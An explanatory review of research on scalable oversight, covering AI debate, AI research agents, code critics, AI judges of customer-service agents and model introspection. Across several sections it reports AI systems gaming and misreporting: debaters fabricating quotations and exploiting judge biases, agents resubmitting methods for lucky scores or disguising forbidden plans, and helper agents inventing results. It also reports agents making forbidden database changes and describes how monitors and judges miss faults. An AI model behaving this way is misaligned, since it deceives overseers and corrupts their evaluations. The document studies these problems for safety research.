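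The judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a separate group with a single adviser, a setup called consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human judgment and consultancy does not.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose the judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic, and the debate group happened to start well below 50% accuracy. If the debate had made these judges choose at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which could account for more than half of the improvement. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. In a related experiment, judges answered a different question about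 the same topic after the debate. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Combining several people's judgments by vote after the debate helped more, raising the groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident people's votes counted for more. People who then discussed the debate with each other did not become more accurate. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgments after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those from people who were at least 85% confident. Only 27.6% of the judgments were that confident.

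Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger panels of models did no better than small ones. In panels of copies of one model, a lone correct judge gave up the right answer more often than a lone incorrect judge adopted it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, which fits the earlier evidence that similar models share errors.

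Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, returned to hidden texts. They asked 369 people to solve detective stories that they had not read. One AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story and had to stick to its facts. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment:

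- They repeated or emphasised an early piece of information to anchor the judge's opinion.
- They made the arguments longer.
- They added logical fallacies, such as presenting only two explanations when there were more.
- They used legal or technical jargon that added no evidence.

On average, these tricks shifted 8.6% of the verdicts towards the side that used them. If judges would otherwise have been evenly divided, that side would win about 59% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the shift is 2.9 to 14.2 percentage points, and the study was too small to show an effect for any one trick.

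The effect may be larger than in typical debates, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none of them the other way. But developers who train debaters to win would select in a similar way. The tricks worked regardless of which suspect was guilty, so training on human verdicts would reward them in both true and false arguments. If both sides used them equally well, the effects might cancel out, but the study did not test this.

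### Training with an opponent

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, but most experiments use models that are already trained. Kenton and colleagues compared the model they had trained on a weaker judge's approval with one trained under debate. In the debate version, a single model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. The solver's reward was *r*, the share of the judge's votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. The judge did not have the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

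Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 45%

of the gap between training on the weak judge's approval and training on the right answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. Developers who have no answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop.

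The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training probably leads debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge.

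The problem got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to fabricate quotations from solutions and to accuse the solver of misreading the problem. The judge often believed the critic, even though it could check the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge's decisions more reliable, although the solver also began to use capital letters and make accusations. Elasky and colleagues had found that extra replies made no difference, but they tested finished models with stronger judges.

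Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training largely overrode this instruction, and the model's accuracy recovered to nearly the same peak as before. This is a mild test, because a model that is following an instruction to be wrong may be much easier to correct than one that has learned to mislead people. Mathematics also has clear right and wrong answers, and the researchers warn that judges may find it harder to separate sound reasoning from persuasion in subjects without them.

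### Errors that the opponent cannot find

Debate is meant to let a judge assess arguments that are too long to check in full. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. The honest opponent says which half of the argument contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten choices, only one step is left, and the judge can check it without reading the other 1,023.

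Debate works only if the opponent can find the error in an argument. In an obfuscated argument, a false conclusion rests on so many plausible steps that neither debater knows which one is wrong. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge why.

For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding a divisor. A dishonest system could still claim that the number is prime, split the possible divisors in two, ten times over, and say that none of the resulting 1,024 ranges contains a divisor. Nobody has a practical way to find out which of these claims is false. An opponent who guessed at each split would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the right range, and that range would still be far too large to search.

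The judge cannot just accept the opponent's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could make the same claim about a correct argument. With prime numbers, the honest system could explain the quick test to the judge. But a system that has learned from millions of examples that a conclusion is false may have no short explanation.

Debates about QuALITY stories mostly avoid this problem because the opponent can search all 6,000 words for a contradiction. Good results on these stories are therefore weak evidence that debate would work on a research project with thousands of connected steps. Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot, in which case the opponent would not even know that the conclusion was false.

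Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They give the two systems different jobs, so that the opponent no longer has to find the error:

1. The prover breaks its main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
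4. The debate continues in the same way on that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

Suppose the prover presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither system can locate the error. The estimator can give each step a 99.9% probability of being correct. These estimates imply about one error in the whole argument, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. To win, the dishonest prover would have to find a step where 99.9% is clearly too high or too low, which requires the kind of search that previously defeated the honest system.

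The same strategy could also defeat a correct argument. If all 1,000 steps are true, an estimator could still give each one 99.9%. The prover could object that a probability is too low, but a difference of 0.1 percentage points is very hard to demonstrate. Treating the steps as independent, the probability that all of them are true would appear to be

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

even though the conclusion is certain. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore assume that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. A conclusion that follows separately from each of three independent pieces of evidence is stable in this sense. If the estimator lowers each piece from 100% to 99%, the probability that at least one is sound is still 99.9999%. A long proof in which every step is essential is not stable unless someone can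 restructure it.

Under this assumption, they prove that an honest system can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The proof also requires people to judge the smallest claims accurately enough. Occasional random mistakes would be less of a problem than predictable ones. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues have shown that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, though varied groups of judges might reduce the risk.

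Even if a proof shows that an honest strategy can win, a model may not learn it. The model has to discover the strategy during training and keep using it. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained against a weakened judge, for example, learned to bluff.

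## Research and code produced by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs, edit files, search the web and decide what to do next, sometimes for days. Someone who receives its finished paper or program sees only the end of this work. To judge the paper or program well, they may need to know which attempts failed, what other people in the field have tried, and what the project was for.

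Human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI systems can do some of the reviewing, but then someone has to evaluate how well they do it.

### Two research questions, graded by the people who asked them

Most tests of AI research use tasks that can be scored automatically. A few developers submit AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but this is an unreliable measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. As with OpenAI's manuscripts, outsiders may also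 see only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They took the main question from a research paper that was not yet public, gave it to an agent, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question.

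They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing the numbers inside it. The other was about an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right predictions. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage and separate credits for computing.

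The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The researchers stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The original authors still rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a score of 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper a 1.

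Some of the faults were visible to any careful reader. The agent working on the alarm had tried a few signals from inside the table model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed that paper, compared this to "proof by example". His other objections required knowledge of the field:

- He recognised the alarm that the agent recommended as either an existing method or a part of another one.
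- He knew that the code for a competing method was public, and asked why the agent had written its own version to compare against. A poor copy would make the agent's alarm look better than it was.
- He knew from his own research that the signals the agent had tried do not work. He could therefore believe the individual negative results and still reject the general conclusion.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, had similar advantages. The agent had tried to make models behave harmfully by training them on small sets of examples, but failed. Africa knew that such behaviour is difficult to produce at all, so he attributed the failure to the examples. He also thought the agent had misunderstood the purpose of the original project, which was partly to give developers a map of traits for training future models. The agent's instructions did not state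 this aim explicitly, and a reviewer with only the agent's paper would not have known about it either.

AI reviewers found many of the same faults without this background. One, given only the finished paper and a review form, pointed out that the traits were hand-picked and that the failure of six signals did not rule out others. It never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright, and it listed the worst faults among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Another AI reviewing tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Both papers were poor, so the experiment also cannot show whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good one or simply rejected every paper.

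Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to learn how the agents had worked, because the finished papers gave little idea of this. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and tried no others, although it had more than 100 hours left. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent. The logs also contained five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

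Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and acceptance starts at 4, so the graders would have had to be very biased to score acceptable papers that low. The team repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw much the same failures. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

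### Ten problems with a score

Agents do much better when they can use a score to check whether an idea has worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults of language models to correct, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistakes, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents, again using Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score based on three to five tests.

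For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that achieves 80% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on the third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore cannot get a good score by improving its results on only the easiest test.

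Chen and colleagues took several other precautions against gaming:

- Agents handed their trained model to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions.
- They did not know about one further test, and the operating system kept its data out of their reach.
- The evaluator disqualified any method that significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
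- Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change after seeing the result. One AI monitor blocked code that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model, and another checked that the code matched the paper.
- An AI auditor called Petri then held conversations designed to provoke the fault. The researchers did not use its results to choose a method.

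For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on the secret test. The researchers had collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with AI safety experience. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation in scores had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the top score would be about five points too high on average.

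Some agents tried to exploit this randomness. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one cheat, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The count includes only cases that the monitoring caught. Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case, so the agents and their reviewer may have had the same blind spots.

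The precautions protect an existing score. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and they had no score to show when an approach was failing. Even a real score can mislead if it is too narrow. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single test, the improvement did not generalise. They also point out that nobody has a test for faults that are still unknown, and that some faults may appear only after days of work, which would make each test too slow for an agent to try hundreds of ideas.

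In an additional experiment, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training examples for an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best version scored 65% on Petri's audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 examples, but here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself. The audit was therefore no longer an independent check, and it could not show whether the improvement extended beyond what Petri measures.

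*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes what could go wrong when researchers have no reliable way to score agents' work. Even without trying to sabotage the research, agents could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that their next system was safe, whereas they would at least know if the agents had failed to find a solution.

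### Planted errors

A reviewer who reports no errors may have checked good work or may have missed the errors in bad work. To tell the difference, someone can insert known errors into the work and count how many the reviewer finds. The result can also be used to estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed, but this estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as easy to find as the real ones. Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of the planted errors and 12 real ones. If the reviewer also finds 60% of real errors, there were about 12 / 0.6 = 20 of them, and the reviewer missed eight. If the reviewer finds only 30% of real errors, there were about 40, and the reviewer missed 28.

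*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of AI reviewers from OpenAI. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it. The programmers also checked that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The same programmers then compared several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* explains that they could easily tell which critiques had caught the bug because they had inserted it themselves. OpenAI used these comparisons to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code.

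The comparisons between critiques would have been much less informative without planted bugs. Many answers contain no serious fault, and when one does, the person comparing critiques may not notice that every critique missed the fault, or may be unable to check an obscure complaint. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The study used bugs that an AI critic had missed, which would, if anything, have favoured the human reviewers.

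Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot. ChatGPT's bugs were also a biased sample, because a person had already caught each of them.

A critic can catch more bugs by issuing more warnings, but more of the warnings will then be wrong. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious bug. One critic catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the sound changes, which gives 30 real warnings and about 10 false ones. A second critic catches 90% and wrongly flags 10%, which gives 45 real warnings and 95 false ones. Engineers using the second critic would have to investigate about 100 more warnings to find 15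 more bugs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed bug would do.

People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as the model's own but with fewer invented problems, because they deleted many of its comments. They still reported more invented problems than people working without it.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. They showed its critiques to a second reviewer, who found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much CriticGPT helped people notice faults, because the 24% comes only from examples in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. A persuasive but mistaken critique could also have lowered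 a rating.

CriticGPT read short pieces of code and could not look at the rest of a project. OpenAI later wrote on its alignment blog that this work was not suitable for practical use, and described a newer reviewer that can search the whole project and run the code. Developers can tell it to report only the most critical problems or as many as possible, so there is still a trade-off between finding more bugs and making fewer incorrect comments. GPT-5.1-Codex found more of the real bugs than GPT-5, and a larger share of its comments were correct.

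### A judge that agrees with itself

Agents also act on behalf of companies, for example by changing a customer's booking. Companies often have no answer key for this work, so they ask a language model to read the conversation and decide whether the agent did well. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared four automatic ways to judge 2,160 simulated conversations with customers of an airline and a shop:

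- **Answer key:** a program compares the final database with the correct one.
- **AI judge:** a model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the agent's actions.
- **AI judge with policy:** the same model also gets the company's rules.
- **Write check:** a simple program checks whether the agent changed the database and whether it should have.

In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel a flight reservation, and the agent did so even though the rules forbade it. The conversation ended politely and the AI judge approved, but the answer key and the write check both showed an error. Im calls such a forbidden change a premature commitment.

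When the AI judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the answer key on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that should have failed according to the answer key.

The judge's consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because it passed about 95% of all the conversations. A judge that passed 95% at random, without reading anything, would agree with itself

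0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of the time. One that passed everything would agree with itself every time. The real judge was more consistent than a random one, but it was consistently too lenient. Asking it again, or taking a vote among repeated answers, would not correct this.

The answer key can also be wrong, so two people independently assessed 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts, then settled their disagreements. With an adjustment for how Im had chosen the sample, the answer key matched their final verdicts on whether the agent had handled the task correctly 81.8% of the time. The AI judge matched them 58.4% of the time, barely better than the 56.8% achieved by always answering yes.

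The people found 11 premature commitments and 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. Im also tested two stronger judges on these conversations. All the judges in the table read the full text, whereas the original judge had received shortened versions of long conversations.

| Evaluator | Premature commitments passed, out of 11 | Correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
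| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 0 | 2 |
| Answer key | 0 | 9 |

The judges from the GPT-4.1 family passed nearly all the forbidden changes, with or without the rules. Without the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, caught five of the 11. With the rules, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations. CriticGPT had the same trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. A company that tested its judge only on forbidden changes would have missed the false alarms.

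The write check got a perfect result partly because Im counted a premature commitment only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is what the program detects. The check caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. In most of the others, the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Someone must also specify in advance which requests should lead to a change. The check is still a useful addition to an AI judge because it is cheap to run and catches a serious error that the AI judges often missed.

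The human verdicts also have limits. They came from Im and one other person at the same organisation. The two agreed on whether the agent had followed the company's rules only 65% of the time at first, and 74% after clarifying the criterion. None of the four original evaluators did better on that question than a judge that always answered "compliant".

Im also put AI checkers between the agent and the database, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In one conversation, the checker repeatedly rejected a valid change to an order because it found no confirmation that the order was still pending. The confirmation began 950 characters into a message, and the checker had received only the first 800. In another, it rejected valid requests because it had not received the part of the conversation where the customer proved their identity. A better model would not have prevented these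 errors, since the checker lacked the information it needed.

Im cites other recent studies that reported similar results. Advani (2026) examined 9,876 records from the same set of customer-service tasks and found that AI judges were poor at telling failures from successes. Mohammadi (2026) found that judges noticed only 45% of the faults in an agent's work when its final answer was correct. A correct answer apparently makes judges less likely to notice faults in how the agent reached it.

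### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Public tests reveal little about how much AI speeds up research inside the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring this speedup requires direct evidence from the companies. Kirgis and colleagues note that the post's own evidence includes Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model.

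In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in a post on the pace of AI development. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

The company has project records that outside reviewers lack, and people could hardly read all of them. But a model may rate work that resembles its own too highly, as AI judges did in the earlier experiments on shared errors. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend. If the ratings always doubled Claude's share, the true figure for August would be 13%, still far above February's. The trend would be unreliable if the bias had grown. For example, a rater that mistakes a confident report for leadership would record a rise as Claude's reports became more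 polished.

The Index also does not measure how good the work is. The agents in the shadow evaluations led their projects almost from start to finish but produced two papers that the original authors rejected.

People who know the projects could check the model's ratings by rating a random sample themselves, without seeing the model's answers. They could also add cases where the answer is known, such as a project that a person led but Claude wrote up, and see whether the model gives Claude the credit.

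## What models report about their own internal states

A model's report about its own internal state, such as that it recommended a hotel mainly because of the price, is harder to check than a claim that Claude led a project, which people can check against the project's records. No human has direct experience of the model's internal state, and the report may just be what a person would typically write in the same situation. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing descriptions whether or not these are true.

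Researchers have one advantage over psychologists who study people. They can record and change every number a model computes. A model processes text in layers. For each word or part of a word, a layer turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers, called activations, make up the model's internal state. Researchers usually don't know what the activations mean, but they can add a pattern whose meaning they do know and check whether the model reports it. The pattern serves as the ground truth, like the bugs that programmers planted to test code reviewers.

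### Four criteria for an introspective report

A model can be right about itself without having examined itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore requires an introspective report to meet four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the report must be true. A model that claims to know something it doesn't know fails this criterion.
- **Grounding:** the report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, is right, but it may only be repeating what developers trained it to say.
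- **Internality:** the state must influence the report inside the model, not through the text it has already written. A model fails if it works out from its own strange replies that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules, since anyone could read those replies.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model must register that it is in the state, not just act on it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model to say "love" while asking what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because it has an impulse to say that word.

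Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, acknowledges that his experiments do not directly demonstrate the fourth. He looks for indirect evidence by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because an impulse to say "love" would not by itself lead the model to answer "yes".

### Concept injection

Lindsey's main experiment has five steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record the activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The remainder is a pattern for dust.
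2. Start a new conversation that has nothing to do with dust. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. Multiply the pattern by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers.
4. Run the same conversation without the pattern, as a control.
5. Count a success only if the model answers coherently, reports an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identifies the right concept.

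Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. It gave no false alarms in 100 control runs. When Lindsey injected the concept at later layers, the model sometimes mentioned it without reporting an injection, or reported one only after using the word.

The model usually did not report the pattern when it was weak, and a very strong pattern dominated its answer. With "dust", for example, its answer was that there was a faint speck of dust. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model was best at recognising abstract nouns such as "justice".

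An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also claim to detect a thought only because doing so lets it talk about the concept. To test this, he told the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

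The experiment verifies only that the model noticed an injection and named the concept. Opus 4.1 also described one injected thought as "overly intense", but it may have made up that description. The model needed a hint about what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the concept.

A denial is weak evidence that nothing happened. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection and the model answers "no" whenever it fails. After a "no", the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to

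0.8 / (0.8 + 1) = 44%

A "yes" is much stronger evidence in this experiment, but not necessarily in ordinary use. Even with no false alarms in 100 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, if only one conversation in 1,000 contained an unusual state, more than 99% of the model's reports of such a state would be false alarms.

Later research suggests that 20% may be well below what models can do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar, Lindsey and colleagues, reports no false alarms from publicly available models across varied prompts. Suppressing the models' tendency to refuse requests raised detection by 53%, and adding a trained pattern raised it by 75% on new concepts. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect how models learned to answer such questions.

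### An injected thought or just something odd

In Lindsey's experiment, every unusual trial was also an injection trial, so a model that could only tell that something was odd would have got the same score. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. These prompts could put the model in an unusual state without anyone changing its activations.

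Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's results when their only options were an injection or nothing, but they also often classified the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers added an option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude because only Anthropic can change its activations.

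They also argue that even a perfect score would not prove introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states as states. A simple program could correctly report an alteration whenever the activations exceeded a threshold, without representing anything about itself. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replies that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

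This dispute is partly about a word. An alarm for unusual model states would be useful to a judge even if it were only a simple threshold. But the obsession prompts show that the judge should not trust the model's account of what caused the state. The model's account of the state's content can also be unreliable. Singh and colleagues cite experiments by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald in which models detected that something was wrong but could not identify the injected concept.

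### Information that does not reach the answer

Zou and colleagues traced how an injection leads to a report in three small models. They showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They scored only the first piece of its answer, so it could not use its own output as evidence. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the words.

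| Model | Found the altered word | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The success rates are probably higher than they would be for typical concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common. With digits in shuffled order as labels, LLaMA reported a change in 87% of the runs that had no change, so Lindsey's finding of no false alarms does not hold for every model and task.

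The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one position in the text to another, and found two small groups with different roles. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position. In one test, the researchers gave the gate heads the values from an injection at one word and the router heads the values from an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' injection in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' injection in 3% to 5%.

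Resetting the gate heads to their normal values made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore contain the information a judge wants and still report that nothing happened.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap of this kind early in training. The researchers used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published versions from many stages of training. They gave the model nine sentences, altered its internal representation of one, and asked it which one they had altered. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to answer the same question.

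| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early (8.4 billion tokens) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model's accuracy was 11.1%, the same as chance, even though the probe could read the information almost perfectly. The released model's accuracy depended heavily on the injection layer, falling to 37.7% when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

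Rubin and colleagues also found that a probe was right 37.2% of the time on an untrained network with random weights. So the network's design alone can carry some trace of an injection to later positions. A trained model may succeed by reading such a trace, which would not require a general ability to examine its own computation. But the probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses this trace.

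These results may also explain an apparent disagreement about base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. None of the base models in Lindsey's experiment did better than chance after he subtracted false alarms, and Macar and colleagues did not find the detection mechanism in base models. OLMo's base model did well, but it only had to choose a sentence and had no option to answer that nothing had changed. Base models may be able to locate a change before they learn to report reliably whether there was one.

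*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers injected a pattern for pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable where the model formed its answer, and the model could be trained to name the state without error. Without such training, however, no way of asking produced more reports of pain than the controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The experiment shows that a model's failure to mention a state is poor evidence that the state is absent, though it does not settle whether the model felt anything.

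### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

People are usually thought to have privileged access to their own minds. You know whether you are hungry without observing your behaviour, while other people have to observe it or ask you. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, tested this idea on models.

In one experiment, researchers recorded how one model, A, responded to many prompts, then trained it to predict its own responses. They trained a second model, B, on the same records to predict A's responses. Both models had to predict, for example, whether A's answer to a certain prompt would be an even number. If A had no information about itself beyond those records, an equally capable B should have predicted A's responses just as well. A did better, which suggests that it had information B lacked.

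Most models' predictions did not match their own behaviour notably better than another model's behaviour until they were trained to make such predictions. Before that training, only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly. Singh and colleagues add that a trained model could succeed by simulating its response and reading off the property in question. It would then be using information that outsiders lack, but would not need to represent its own internal state.

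Siyuan Song and colleagues looked for a similar advantage in judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), models' reports in that study seemed to match their own behaviour better than that of other models, but similarity between models explained most of the difference. A model's reports may therefore appear to show self-knowledge when they only reflect how models of its type behave.

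*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that this is also largely true of other behaviour. The researchers asked models how often they behaved in certain ways and compared the answers with measurements. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour with a score of 0.35. This comparison slightly favours the other models, because the second score is based on an average over several models, which reduces random errors. But each model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with a difference of 0.02. Training a model on records of its behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour.

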